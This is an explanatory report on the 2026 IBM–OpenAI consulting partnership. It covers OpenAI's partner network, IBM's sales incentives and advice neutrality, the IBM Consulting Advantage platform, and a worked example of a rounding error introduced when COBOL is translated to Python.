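# The IBM and OpenAI partnership on secure AI for government and business

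## What IBM and OpenAI announced in August 2026

On 13 August 2026 IBM and OpenAI announced a partnership under which IBM's consultants will sell OpenAI's artificial intelligence to large organizations and build it into the systems those organizations already run. OpenAI supplies the models, the products that run on them, and training for IBM's staff. IBM supplies the consultants, the software platform they work on, its knowledge of particular industries, and a security service. IBM (2026) said the two companies intend to create products for financial services, government, telecommunications and retail.

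### The companies and their products

IBM sells software, large computers and consulting. IBM Consulting took in $5.3 billion of the company's $17.1 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to the results IBM (2026) published in October. It is a systems integrator, a firm that fits products from several suppliers into a client's existing computer systems. A bank or a tax office may run decades-old programs alongside newly bought ones and keep records in several databases that aren't connected, and the integrator has to make a new product work with all of these.

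IBM Consulting routinely sells other companies' technology. *IBM Validates OpenAI’s Push-Pull-Partner Enterprise Strategy*, from the technology research firm Forrester, cites IBM's own figure that at least 40% of its consulting revenue involves a partner. It also reports that 130,000 consultants use IBM's platform.

OpenAI makes the ChatGPT chatbot and the models underneath it. In the release, IBM refers to "frontier models like GPT-5.6", using the usual term for the most capable general AI models available at a given time. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents Sol as the flagship, Terra as a cheaper model for everyday work, and Luna as the fastest and least expensive. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2, and the arrangement presumably extends to them because IBM named GPT-5.6 only as an example.

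The release also covers two OpenAI agents, Codex and ChatGPT Work. An agent is an AI model that breaks a goal into smaller jobs and works through them using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a database. Codex writes, changes and reviews software. ChatGPT Work, which launched five weeks before IBM's announcement, applies the same technology to office tasks.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), a user connects ChatGPT Work to email, shared files, customer records and similar systems, then asks for a finished piece of work, such as an explanation of why last month's spending missed the budget. The agent finds the figures, builds the spreadsheet and drafts the slides, working for several hours if necessary. The user can watch, redirect it and approve important actions, while the organization's administrators decide what data it can read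 and what it can do. In July 2026, OpenAI said Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, over a million of whom used it for something other than software development. OpenAI also said ChatGPT Work had cut its finance team's month-end close and forecasting from days to hours, but it was describing its own product and gave no supporting measurements.

The partnership is mostly about agents, which matters for the security claim in IBM's headline. A chatbot with no access to a client's systems can give bad advice, but an agent with permission to send email, edit files or change code can do damage directly.

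### Three areas of work

IBM divided the planned work into three areas, the broadest of which is redesigning everyday office processes. IBM will build OpenAI's models and both agents into IBM Consulting Advantage, the platform on which its consultants use AI in client projects. The consultants can then use the software to analyze a client's written procedures, look for wasted effort, and automate some of the steps. The release singles out finance, procurement, customer operations and human resources. Government departments and companies both have these functions, which is one reason the same offer could plausibly serve both.

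The companies also plan to modernize old applications. Many large organizations depend on programs that few of their current staff understand well enough to change safely. IBM wants to pair Codex and ChatGPT Work with its own engineers to update these programs and write new ones faster. Kovar (2026) reports in *IBM’s Enterprise AI Bet Is Paying Off* that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, explained the commercial reasoning on an October call with financial analysts. Krishna argued that clients who want value from AI have to rewrite or modernize their applications first, and that this drives demand for OpenShift, a product of IBM's Red Hat business that can run those applications. IBM therefore stands to gain from modernization regardless of which company's model does the rewriting.

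The remaining area is cybersecurity and AI risk management. In June, IBM (2026) announced that it had joined Daybreak, OpenAI's cyber defense program. The August agreement adds a plan to combine OpenAI's models with IBM Autonomous Security, a service in which several agents coordinate the response to attacks. IBM also promised help with the risks of AI models themselves, and mentioned "governance gaps" and operational risks that hold back adoption.

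"Secure AI" here means both using OpenAI's models to defend a client's systems and keeping those models from causing harm once they are inside. IBM pointed to an existing service and an existing program for defense, but for the risk from the models it stated only an aim, with no test, standard or dedicated product. Nothing in the announcement indicates that the companies have solved this second problem, though a buyer could easily read "secure" in the headline that way.

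### The problem the companies say they are solving

Andy Baldwin, who leads IBM Consulting, said in the release that organizations struggle to fit AI into complicated existing operations securely and on a large scale, and that "the challenge is not access to AI technologies". Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, said the organizations that are pulling ahead have turned AI into "a trusted part of how their business operates".

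Both executives have an obvious interest in this diagnosis, since IBM sells integration. But competitors that could simply sell access to a model have also put money into helping clients use it, having decided that access alone isn't enough. Greiner (2026), in *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services*, notes that OpenAI announced its own deployment company in May 2026, a week after Anthropic launched a comparable effort, and that Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business had also started sending engineers to work with clients.

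The same trend makes the IBM agreement look less special. Mark Tauschek, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Greiner that such deals were becoming "table stakes" and that this one was good publicity for both companies but "certainly not differentiating". Forrester's analysts were more positive. They saw the deal as a sign that IBM was now "squarely behind OpenAI", and they rated IBM above other consulting firms for work in regulated industries, based on what other technology suppliers had told them.

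Tauschek has the stronger argument, at least on exclusivity. IBM's *Artificial intelligence news* lists a June 2026 agreement with Google Cloud that also set up a dedicated practice and combined Google's AI with IBM Consulting Advantage. In November IBM announced another product with Microsoft, again with engineers who work alongside the client. IBM backs OpenAI as one of several suppliers. That may well suit clients, and Forrester itself advises them not to make OpenAI their only source of models. Forrester's point about regulated industries is harder to dismiss and bears more directly on government, although it concerns IBM's general reputation rather than anything IBM has yet done with OpenAI.

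### How large a part government plays

Government has a small part in the announcement. IBM's headline uses the word "enterprises", which in this industry usually means large companies. The word "government" appears once in the body of the release, second in a list of four industries. Baldwin and Dresser don't mention it, and it isn't in the descriptions of the three areas of work. IBM says its teams will work in "highly regulated environments", which could include public agencies but fits banks and telephone companies equally well. The only other reference is in the standard description of IBM at the end, where the company lists governments among the users of its cloud software, which they are regardless of the partnership with OpenAI.

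The stronger emphasis on government came from the trade press. ExecutiveBiz, which covers federal contractors, ran its story the next day. Edwards (2026), in *IBM, OpenAI Partner to Advance Secure AI for Government*, wrote that the companies would help "enterprises and government agencies", and moved government to the front of the list of industries. The article mentions no agency, contract or product that wasn't in IBM's release. It carries a promotion for a conference on federal technology, and its readers sell to the government, so the change of emphasis makes sense. Intelligence Community News' *IBM and OpenAI partner* reprinted IBM's wording.

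IBM's service page for the partnership, *OpenAI consulting services* (2026), has no separate offer for government. The only public body among its client success stories is NHS England, for which IBM modernized a health app that lets 14 million patients manage their care. IBM doesn't describe that project as using OpenAI's technology. The page has the same date as the announcement, so the results on it are unlikely to have come from the new partnership.

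### What the release leaves out

The release lacks several details a government buyer would look for. IBM named no agency, gave no contract value or price, and set no date for a government product. It also didn't mention any security authorization, such as one under FedRAMP, the US government program that assesses cloud services for federal use. IBM gave little more detail on the commercial side, where it named no client in any of the other three industries.

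The release is also inconsistent about what has already happened. At the top, IBM "launches" a dedicated OpenAI practice, with thousands of consultants trained. Further down, IBM "will also launch" that practice, and the thousands of consultants are still obtaining their certifications. Similarly, the partnership "embeds" OpenAI's models in the IBM Consulting Advantage platform in one paragraph, and IBM "will embed" them a few paragraphs later. The future tense is probably more accurate, because it matches the disclaimer that IBM (2026) placed at the end of the version it sent to news agencies. The disclaimer says that statements about the two firms' future direction can change without notice and "represent goals and objectives only". A client therefore can't treat the release as a commitment to deliver anything. IBM attaches similar wording to many of its announcements, so it is no sign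 of particular doubt about OpenAI.

Government agencies could already use OpenAI's latest model without IBM. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported on 4 August, nine days before the IBM announcement, that agencies could use GPT-5.6 through ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations, which held a FedRAMP authorization. This fits well with Baldwin's remark about access. If IBM has something to offer an agency, it is connecting the model to the agency's own records and programs.

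### Clients and contracts since August

A search of IBM's announcements and of press coverage from September to early December 2026 found no named client under the partnership, no agency contract, and no joint product for government. IBM's list of AI news, which runs to 10 November, has no item about OpenAI after the August release. IBM's *Latest News*, which covers all subjects, has none between the release and 10 September.

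IBM did publicize consulting work in those months. In early October it announced that Providence, a US health system, had cut the administrative effort of hiring managers by 90% with the help of AI and automation. Later that month it described new features in a Formula 1 team's mobile app, which it had built with IBM Consulting Advantage, the platform that is supposed to carry OpenAI's models. In its summary of the app project, IBM credits that platform and Bob, its own software development agent. Neither that summary nor the one for the Providence project mentions OpenAI.

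The October financial results also support this. Consulting revenue was flat on the year before, or up 2% after adjusting for exchange rates, and IBM's breakdown of the segment has no line for OpenAI work. That was to be expected, since the agreement was only ten weeks old. Krishna's presentation of IBM's AI strategy to analysts the same day is slightly stronger evidence, because he organized it around four groups of products that IBM owns.

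The partnership may still have clients. Large organizations often don't let their suppliers name them. An agency could also use an existing IBM contract to order work involving OpenAI's models, and nobody would have to issue a press release. Coverage of late November and December is also thin, so a very recent award could be missing.

The government agreement that did make news in this period was OpenAI's own. On 10 September, *Trump admin partners with OpenAI to equip federal employees with artificial intelligence* (McGreevy and Mizell, 2026) reported that the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, had secured a 50% discount on OpenAI's models with no minimum spend. Agencies can therefore get the models at half price through this deal, and would need IBM only to put them to use.

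## How the two companies sell and staff the work

OpenAI relies on outside firms for much of the work of putting its models to use. The OpenAI Partner Network is its program for firms that sell and deploy its products, and IBM's consultants get their OpenAI training through it. The contract between IBM and OpenAI is private, so the network's rules are the best public guide to what OpenAI expects of IBM and what IBM gets in return.

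### How OpenAI ranks its partners

OpenAI (2026) announced the network on 14 June and opened it in July. Its three tiers, from lowest to highest, are Select, Advanced and Elite. OpenAI assigns each firm a tier based on its sales, its staff's technical ability, how actively it sells alongside OpenAI, and its experience deploying the products. OpenAI promised "a high bar" for every tier but gave no thresholds.

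Colleen Kapase, who runs OpenAI's partner program, told CRN, a trade publication for technology resellers, how a firm moves up in the program (*OpenAI Unveils Partner Program, $150M Investment; Channel Chief Sees ‘Massive Opportunity’ Ahead*). A firm starts by earning a specialization, which marks deeper expertise in one subject, such as Codex, cybersecurity or agents. OpenAI then looks at how many sales it is pursuing with the firm and how many projects the firm has delivered. Elite firms must also send staff to OpenAI's headquarters, where its deployment engineers teach its most advanced course. Participants must work through realistic case studies to pass.

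Under the rules Kapase described in June, a partner could move up by selling and installing a lot of OpenAI's products, whether or not clients liked the results. She said OpenAI would "probably" add customer satisfaction to the criteria over time.

In November OpenAI added 18 "competencies", or labels for partners' expertise. Four cover products and the rest cover industries, according to *OpenAI Channel Chief* (Haranas, 2026). Kapase said they help customers and OpenAI's own salespeople see which partner is expert in what. They could therefore affect which firms OpenAI introduces to its clients.

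OpenAI also set aside $150 million for partners. Kapase said in June that the money would pay for training and marketing and offset some of the cost of delivering projects. By November it was also paying for pilots and for hackathons at clients' offices, and she expected more funding in 2027. Even if IBM received all $150 million, that would be less than 3% of its consulting revenue for one quarter. Introductions to clients and early knowledge of OpenAI's products are probably worth more to IBM than the subsidy.

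### The target of 300,000 consultants

OpenAI originally aimed to have 300,000 certified consultants by the end of 2026, and Kapase confirmed in June that this meant "300,000 individuals". By November the goal had become 300,000 badges, according to *OpenAI Partner Network Hits 2,500 Partners And 300K Badges* (Haranas, 2026). Badges are awarded for completing training in a particular subject. OpenAI offers about 15 kinds, and one person can earn several.

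On 18 November Kapase said the network would "blow through" 300,000 badges that month, but according to the headline of the same article, it had already reached that number. Five days later Haranas again wrote that partners had earned 300,000. OpenAI has met the badge target, or come very close, more than a month before the deadline. The number of certified people is almost certainly lower. If each person held two badges on average, 150,000 people would be certified, half of OpenAI's original goal.

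The badges are also unevenly spread across the network's 2,500 or so firms. The average is 120 per firm, but Eliza, a consultancy that specializes in OpenAI's products, has earned roughly 500. How recent a firm's badges are may matter to a client as much as how many it has. Kapase pointed out in June that OpenAI was making major releases every six weeks, so a consultant could no longer certify in January and sell on that knowledge for the rest of the year.

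### What IBM has taken on

IBM said in August that it would join the Elite tier of OpenAI's partner network, and OpenAI now lists it there in its partner directory. IBM said the status reflected "the companies' shared focus" on secure AI, and didn't mention past sales or projects. The network had been open for only about a month, so IBM had little time to build a record inside it. IBM may have qualified on earlier work, but the Elite label doesn't prove that it has completed many OpenAI projects.

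IBM is also creating an OpenAI Practice, a group of consulting staff who specialize in OpenAI's products. IBM's release gives the number of staff as "thousands", but Techzine's *IBM expands collaboration with OpenAI* cites a TechCrunch interview in which Mike Healy, a managing partner at IBM Consulting, spoke of tens of thousands. Most will be existing employees who take extra courses in Codex, cybersecurity and OpenAI's API, the interface through which other software uses its models.

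Mohamad Ali, the head of IBM Consulting, said in CRN's *IBM Consulting’s Mohamad Ali Details ‘Human Plus Digital Labor’ AI Model* that the business has 150,000 consultants, 33,000 of whom hold Microsoft certifications. If IBM certified 20,000 people on OpenAI's products, that would be about one consultant in eight, fewer than hold Microsoft certifications.

Clients would work mostly with small teams called forward-deployed units. Ali said the units range from about three members to about eight. In a unit of three, a senior person designs the system and two junior colleagues build and test the agents. Andy Baldwin told Channel Dive, another trade publication, that the teams combine engineers with an expert in the client's industry and someone who knows the process they are changing. AI agents do part of the unit's own work, including coding, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *IBM offers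 small senior teams to make AI work in real world*.

These units predate the OpenAI agreement. Ali said IBM had been supplying them for several quarters, including to Amazon's cloud business for Amazon's own clients. Some of them will now train with OpenAI.

Forrester reports that IBM will market and sell OpenAI's products jointly with OpenAI, train its sales teams to do so, and "commit to a sales number". That sales target is the commitment that matters most for IBM's independence, but IBM's press release mentions only a "joint go-to-market partnership". Forrester doesn't give the number, the period it covers or the consequences of missing it. It is also unclear whether any consultant's pay depends on it.

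### An invented sale, from first contact to running system

Suppose a state revenue department has 40,000 unanswered letters from taxpayers who dispute their bills. IBM already maintains the department's tax database, and IBM's account manager hears about the backlog. The department, its backlog and the order of events are invented, but the public record supports many of the steps.

The account manager and an OpenAI salesperson visit the head of the department together. Kapase told Haranas that OpenAI and its partners approach clients this way, at the chief executive or board level. The visit would presumably count toward the joint selling that OpenAI looks for when it ranks IBM.

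IBM then proposes a pilot on 500 old letters, and OpenAI pays part of the cost. OpenAI's fund covers pilots, but it is a guess that OpenAI would spend it on an IBM project or on one for a public body.

If the pilot goes well, Ali told CRN, IBM's software reads the department's written procedures, marks the steps that an agent could handle, estimates how many fewer staff the work would need, and writes specifications for the agents. Ali said a client can feed these specifications into Codex or into Claude Code, Anthropic's competing product. The department could technically still choose another supplier, but it is unlikely to start again after finishing a pilot with OpenAI's model, partly at OpenAI's expense.

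The department signs a contract with IBM for the project. Ali said IBM prefers a fixed price and often proposes payment by results, though some clients' procurement departments can't handle that. The department probably needs a separate agreement for OpenAI's models. Forrester tells buyers to expect a relationship with each company, and to be wary if IBM offers to include OpenAI's technology in its own contract.

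A forward-deployed unit of three arrives. The senior member designs a system in which an agent reads each letter, looks up the taxpayer's record and drafts a reply for a tax officer to approve. The other two build it with Codex and connect it to the database. If they get stuck, they may be able to ask OpenAI's deployment engineers for help, since one purpose of the advanced training for partners is to work more closely with those engineers.

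Finally, IBM teaches the tax officers to use the system. Kapase said that buying a license does not guarantee that ChatGPT Work will function for a client, and that OpenAI's fund can help pay to get the client's staff using it.

IBM earns a fee for the project and may win a further contract to maintain the system. If the price is fixed, it also keeps the savings if agents shorten the job. It can count the project toward its Elite status as well. OpenAI earns money for as long as the department uses the models. IBM may also get a commission or discount on OpenAI's products, but the companies haven't disclosed any financial terms, so a client can't tell how much IBM gains from the sale of the model.

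### Why each side wants the deal

OpenAI is trying to catch up with Anthropic among business customers. Forrester's analysts think OpenAI benefited at first from people who used ChatGPT at home and wanted it at work, then fell behind when Anthropic produced better tools for programming and office tasks. Channel Dive reported in June that Anthropic had opened its partner network three months before OpenAI did.

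The evidence on whether OpenAI or Anthropic led among business users is mixed. Channel Dive cites an analysis by Ramp, a business-spending company, in which Anthropic edged past OpenAI in April. In data from the research firm Futurum Group, OpenAI still led, although Anthropic had more than doubled its business presence in a year. Both comparisons predate the IBM deal, and the ranking may have changed since. By late November, Kapase put weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, at about 35 million, roughly seven times the July figure. That total isn't limited to business customers, but it suggests OpenAI is no longer struggling to find users for Codex.

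Consultancies can help because they already have large companies as clients and know how those companies work. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Channel Dive that OpenAI had come to see adopting AI as a change to the client's business as well as its technology. He also thought OpenAI wanted revenue growth soon. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced plans to sell shares to the public.

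IBM needs new work because AI is reducing what it earns from its old work. Ali gave the example of a carmaker that used to pay $100 million for application maintenance and now wants to pay $70 million because it assumes AI will do part of the job. He said IBM's AI projects were growing much faster than the rest of the business. IBM needs that growth because its consulting revenue rose only 1% in the second quarter, after adjusting for exchange rates. It already does much of its consulting with partners, so a new alliance fits how it does business.

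IBM can also sell its own products to a partner's clients. Ali explained that when IBM supplies a unit for one of Amazon's projects, it then offers IBM-built agents to the client. IBM could do the same on OpenAI projects.

The two companies' interests partly conflict, because OpenAI's own deployment company does work that IBM would also like to do. Constellation Research's *IBM, OpenAI forge AI consulting, delivery pact* notes that the deployment company acquired a firm called Tomoro. For now there seems to be enough demand for both, and Forrester thinks OpenAI can't reach enough clients without outside firms.

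### Accenture, Leidos and other competitors

IBM partnered with OpenAI later than several of its rivals. When Forrester assessed ten leading AI consulting firms in early 2026, Accenture, BCG, Capgemini and McKinsey were already launch partners in an OpenAI program that Forrester called "vaguely defined". In April, OpenAI announced it was working with Accenture, Capgemini, CGI, Cognizant, Infosys, PwC and Tata Consultancy Services to bring Codex to large companies, according to techpartner.news' *OpenAI leans on global consultancies to expand Codex use in large companies* (2026). Accenture was also among the first members of the Partner Network in June. IBM isn't named in any of these groups, though the published lists may be incomplete.

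Accenture therefore has the longer public record with OpenAI. Forrester argues that because IBM makes software as well as selling advice, it can fit OpenAI's models into products such as Red Hat's and help secure the result. Forrester says only IBM can do this today, but that Accenture and the Indian firm HCL are close behind, so IBM's advantage may not last.

For government work, the more relevant comparison is Leidos, a large US federal contractor. *Leidos, OpenAI Partner To Deploy AI Across Federal Agencies* (Cheng, 2026) dates Leidos's partnership with OpenAI to 22 January 2026, almost seven months before IBM's. Leidos and OpenAI named health services, national security and defense among their targets. Joseph Larson, OpenAI's vice president for government, said in FedScoop's *OpenAI, Leidos partner to deploy AI for federal agency missions* that the aim was to go beyond supplying ChatGPT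 and apply AI to "large-scale government missions". Engineers from both firms were to work together on these projects, and Leidos suggested supply chain monitoring as one possible use.

The Leidos agreement focuses on federal agencies, and OpenAI's head of government business spoke for it, while IBM's announcement barely mentions government. FedScoop doesn't name an agency or a contract under the Leidos deal either, so Leidos is ahead only in focusing on government and moving earlier. An agency that wants OpenAI's models and help using them can choose from at least two large suppliers, and should ask both what they have delivered.

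### Whether IBM can give neutral advice

The agreement gives IBM several reasons to favor OpenAI's models, even though clients who hire IBM for advice on AI may expect it to recommend whichever model suits the job. IBM has a sales target to reach and an Elite status to keep, and OpenAI's fund can make a pilot cheaper. Once thousands of consultants have trained on Codex, IBM will also want to find them Codex work. These incentives can affect the advice without anyone acting dishonestly, because consultants who know one product well tend to notice the problems it can solve.

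IBM's main defense is that it has similar reasons to recommend OpenAI's competitors. In June, it launched a Google Cloud practice with thousands of certified consultants, its own forward-deployed engineers, and a set of agents designed for Google's Gemini models (IBM, 2026). IBM and Google called the practice a "multi-billion-dollar opportunity" and included government among their target industries. IBM gave no dollar figure for the OpenAI agreement. Based on the published figures, IBM appears to have more to gain from Google than from OpenAI.

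The Anthropic agreement is weaker evidence. The terms that IBM (2025) published in October 2025 are much narrower than those of the OpenAI partnership, although Techzine calls the two "similar". IBM agreed to build Anthropic's Claude models into some of its software, starting with a tool for programmers that more than 6,000 IBM staff were testing. The announcement doesn't mention a consulting practice, staff certification or joint selling. IBM's consultants can use Claude, and Ali described the firm as a sales channel for Anthropic as well as for OpenAI and Google. But nothing public shows that IBM Consulting has a sales commitment to Anthropic like the one Forrester reports for OpenAI.

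Fixed prices also protect the client to some extent. If IBM has promised a working system for a set sum, it loses money by choosing a model that can't do the job. This protection doesn't help much when two models would both work and one of them brings IBM closer to its sales target.

Tauschek, the Info-Tech analyst, gave Greiner a different reason not to worry, which is that companies will pick their AI supplier first and then hire a consulting firm that works with it. If he is right, IBM will often have no say in which supplier a client uses, though it would still influence how much the client buys.

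IBM's advice is therefore unlikely to be fully neutral, though IBM probably won't push OpenAI on every client, because it would lose sales of Google's products. The size of any bias depends on a sales number that nobody outside IBM and OpenAI knows. The bigger concern for the client is whether it needs one of these expensive models at all, since IBM's deals with OpenAI and Google both give IBM a reason to say yes.

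Forrester advises clients to divide a job into smaller tasks and send each one to the model that suits it, which makes it easier to replace OpenAI later. It also suggests testing the partnership by asking IBM for an improvement to an OpenAI product and seeing whether OpenAI soon adds it to its plans. An agency could go further and ask IBM to disclose any target or payment connected with OpenAI, then run the same pilot with a competing model and with a simpler system before it signs.

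## How OpenAI's models are used inside IBM's consulting platform

IBM Consulting Advantage, the platform that is due to include OpenAI's models, is an internal tool. Clients normally receive what the consultants make with it, such as a redesigned hiring process or a rewritten program. The platform's design therefore determines which model consultants use on a client's problem and who checks the result.

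### The parts of IBM Consulting Advantage

IBM built what Ali, the head of IBM Consulting, calls an "uber harness", which puts IBM's own agents on top of models from any supplier. He told CRN that IBM's competitors began by buying AI licenses and telling their staff to be productive, which "just didn't work".

OpenAI's models join the platform's bottom layer as one choice among several. When the platform launched in January 2024, consultants could already switch between IBM's models and other companies' and compare the answers (IBM, 2024). That October, Ali (2024) announced in *IBM Expands Capabilities in IBM Consulting Advantage* that IBM's own Granite model had become the default. IBM's August release about OpenAI doesn't mention a new default.

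A router above the models picks one for each job and keeps costs down. Ali said the platform processes about half a trillion tokens a month, at an average of $2.58 per million. (A token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word.) That is roughly $1.3 million a month, which is less than $9 per consultant and under 0.1% of IBM's consulting revenue. The bill is currently tiny compared with what IBM spends on people, but it could rise sharply if thousands of consultants start using Codex, because a coding agent rereads large files as it works.

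The platform also includes controls over data and AI agents. At the launch, IBM described workspaces limited to one project team, private copies of models that don't store data or train on it, and a warning when a consultant's prompt contains personal information. For the version that clients run themselves on Amazon's cloud, IBM also describes a gateway that controls which systems an agent can reach and how often, and a log that traces each action back to a policy. The gateway can block a bad action, while the log mainly helps people work out afterward what went wrong. IBM's consultants presumably have similar controls, since the two versions share their technology.

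The top layer is the library of agents, which Ali calls "digital workers". His definition covers anything that calls a language model, so a digital worker may be much simpler than Codex. IBM's staff built about 50,000 of them. A product team then tested them and cut the number to 6,000, sorted into 155 packs. A project to build a bank's new website might get about ten people and a pack of 20 or 30 digital workers. The people and agents share a chat room, where the agents write requirements, then code, then tests.

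The size of the library is a poor guide to what it can do. In March, *Consulting's AI moment* (Ali, 2026) put the number of assistants and agents at "over 3,000". Five months later, Ali told CRN there were 6,000. By November, IBM was counting 6,000 "agents and assets", a looser category. Ali also said the digital workers earn badges from Pearson, the education company, so that IBM isn't certifying its own agents. That is better than no outside check, but Pearson is an IBM client and is developing the certification with IBM.

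Published figures for the number of consultants range from 130,000 to 160,000. The oldest and highest is 160,000, which IBM gave at the launch and printed as "160,000+" in a brochure in October 2024. SiliconANGLE's *IBM’s newest consulting service pairs human experts with digital workers* (2026) still used it in January, but Ali used 150,000 in August, and IBM now gives "nearly 150,000" on its page for the platform. Forrester's 130,000 is the number of consultants using the platform. The figures are consistent if the consulting staff has shrunk by about 10,000 since 2024 and nearly nine in ten of the remaining consultants use the platform. IBM hasn't explained what counts as use, so the 130,000 might include people who open it once a month.

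About 30% of IBM Consulting's largest projects, or some 600 out of 2,000, depend on the agents, according to CRN's *IBM Consulting Leverages Thousands Of AI Agents Across Security, Transformation Projects*.

### The version that clients can buy

In January 2026 IBM began offering Enterprise Advantage, which IBM (2026) describes as a way for a client to build and run its own AI platform using technology from Consulting Advantage. IBM's staff use Consulting Advantage to do work that clients pay for, while the client's own employees use the Enterprise Advantage platform, in whichever cloud the client already has.

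The service on Amazon's cloud combines the platform, a marketplace of ready-made agents for jobs such as procurement and document processing, and consultants to set them up. IBM offers 90-day programs that end with agents doing real work. IBM has also said that programs are starting in the public sector, but it has not named a client.

The OpenAI agreement covers Consulting Advantage, and IBM's release doesn't mention Enterprise Advantage. A client could probably still connect OpenAI's models to Enterprise Advantage, because IBM says the service works with both open and closed models, but the partnership may not include this.

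The distinction between the two products is unclear in practice. In May, IBM (2026) announced Process Studio, a tool for redesigning workflows, as an update to Enterprise Advantage. By November, when IBM (2026) launched a joint platform with Microsoft, the same tool was part of Consulting Advantage. In August, seven months after Enterprise Advantage went on sale with a catalog of agents, Ali told CRN that IBM hadn't decided how to license digital workers to clients who want to buy them.

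IBM keeps its "skills", the packages of instructions and scripts that agents use, in a central store. The platform downloads a skill into an AI tool when a consultant needs it, and the skill then disappears from the tool. Ali calls this IBM's "moat" against other consulting firms. It could also mean that a client's agents work less well after the project ends, so the contract should list what the client keeps.

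IBM announced in May that Consulting Advantage had a FedRAMP authorization on Amazon's government cloud, but the authorization alone doesn't establish whether OpenAI's models may handle a US agency's data there.

### Redesigning a workflow

A tool called Procedure Eater reads a client's written procedures, breaks the work into small units and compares them with a blueprint, IBM's own model of how such a process should run. Ali says the blueprint draws on 30 years of projects. For each unit, it specifies whether to use ordinary code or AI and, if AI, how a person should be involved.

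In Ali's example of the results a client might get, the software finds 18 units of work and can redesign nine of them well and one less well. He didn't mention the other eight, which presumably stay as they are. The software also produces a presentation for the client's board. If the board approves, Process Studio writes the specifications for Codex or a competing tool.

The most important choice for a government department is whether to use code or AI for a task. Code gives the same answer every time, so it suits a fixed rule, such as one requiring a second signature on payments above $10,000. A language model suits work that fixed rules handle badly, such as working out what a taxpayer is asking for in a letter. If the department also used a model to apply the payment rule, it could treat identical cases differently.

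IBM's largest published example is an unnamed client whose 1,400 procedures yielded more than 1,000 possible improvements. IBM projected that the new workflows would cut operating costs by more than 25% in 18 months. It published that projection in May 2026 and described the project as recent, so the saving is still a forecast.

Managers decide whether to build the new process, and staff approve individual cases once it is running if the blueprint calls for that. Both checks can fail. Managers may approve a plan based on procedures that staff stopped following years ago. Ali said the software can work with incomplete documents and identify what is missing, but if IBM fills the gaps from its blueprint, the client gets a description of how other organizations work. In government, some steps that look wasteful exist for a legal reason. A 30-day wait before a benefit stops may look like a delay,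 but it gives the claimant time to appeal.

Approving individual cases takes up most of the time in a security investigation, according to Ali's figures. A person used to need 45 minutes for each one. The agents now take two minutes, and a person then spends 13 minutes checking their work, so IBM has cut the total by two thirds. Any further reduction would have to come mainly from the checks. Ali said most of the 70,000 investigations in a recent month were fine when people checked them, but he didn't give an error rate, so it's hard to tell how much checking is enough.

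Automating a broken process can also make it faster without fixing it, according to a warning quoted in Futurum's *IBM as Client Zero* (2026), an analyst report on IBM's internal use of AI.

### Rewriting old programs with Codex

Old programs in banks and government departments are often written in COBOL, a language from around 1960, and run on mainframes, the large central computers that IBM makes. IBM doesn't explain in its release how Codex would rewrite them, but OpenAI's *Modernizing your Codebase with Codex* (2025) describes a method in detail, using a COBOL investment management system as an example.

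The engineers first choose one small part of the system, such as a daily report. Codex reads the relevant programs and writes a plain-language account of what they do, which data they use, and what the risks are. It then drafts a design for the replacement and a plan for testing it before writing any new code. The engineers run the old and new programs on the same input, compare the output, and ask Codex for the smallest change that would remove each difference. Once everything matches, they use the documents as templates for the next part.

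OpenAI leaves several tasks to engineers. They confirm which jobs still run, because old systems contain programs that nobody uses anymore. They add information the code doesn't contain, such as who is responsible for a report. They also review the new code, which OpenAI describes as a first draft. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* describes a similar division of work, in which the model drafts the tests and the client's team decides whether they are sufficient.

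The guide describes a useful method but doesn't show that it works. OpenAI's example ends with draft modules that can't yet run as a program and tests that still contain placeholders.

The comparison step is also harder than the guide suggests. Cognition (2026) points out that coding agents usually run on Linux machines, where they can read COBOL but can't run it, because the program depends on the mainframe's databases and job controls. The agent therefore can't find mistakes the usual way, by running the code and looking at the result. Cognition also puts the failure rate of COBOL modernization projects at 68%. It sells a coding agent for this work, so it has a reason to emphasize the difficulty, but the technical point is sound. Someone has to run the old program on the mainframe and pass the results to Codex. IBM should be good at this, since it builds the machines.

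IBM also has its own coding agent for this work, Bob, which chooses among several models. When IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, described Bob to investors in January, he named Anthropic's Claude, Mistral and IBM's Granite, according to the remarks IBM published. Since October, clients have been able to run Bob on their own machines, even on networks cut off from the internet. An agency that won't let its source code leave its own systems might well prefer that option to Codex, so some of the modernization work advertised as part of the partnership may never involve OpenAI.

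### One benefits rule, from old code to new

Take an invented state program that decides who qualifies for a benefit. It counts 80% of a household's monthly earnings, in whole dollars, and approves the household if the result is $1,500 or less. The COBOL line is:

`COMPUTE COUNTED-INCOME = GROSS-INCOME * 0.80`

The field for counted income has no room for cents. COBOL drops them unless the programmer adds the word ROUNDED, which this one didn't. Nothing on the line mentions any of this. Suppose Codex translates it into Python, a modern language, as:

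`counted_income = round(gross_income * 0.80)`

The new line looks like a faithful copy, but it rounds to the nearest dollar.

| Monthly earnings | 80% of earnings | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,875.00 | $1,500.00 | $1,500, approved | $1,500, approved |
| $1,875.80 | $1,500.64 | $1,500, approved | $1,501, refused |
| $1,877.00 | $1,501.60 | $1,501, refused | $1,502, refused |

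The new program wrongly refuses households earning between $1,875.63 and $1,876.24, a range of about 60 cents. A test that compared only the decisions would probably miss this error. With 1,000 made-up households whose earnings were spread evenly between zero and $3,000, the chance that any fell in that range would be less than one in five.

The engineers would catch the mistake if they added test cases just above and below the limit. They would also catch it by comparing the counted income as well as the decision. The two programs' income figures differ for about half of all households, so the error would show up almost at once. This approach is consistent with OpenAI's guide, which lists rounding among the known risks and calls for the team to decide in advance which outputs to compare.

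A matching result still wouldn't prove that the new program is right. If the law requires rounding to the nearest dollar, the old program has been approving a few households by mistake for decades, and a perfect translation would repeat the mistake. Codex can point out the difference, but an official who knows the law has to decide which version to keep.

### How IBM measured its gains

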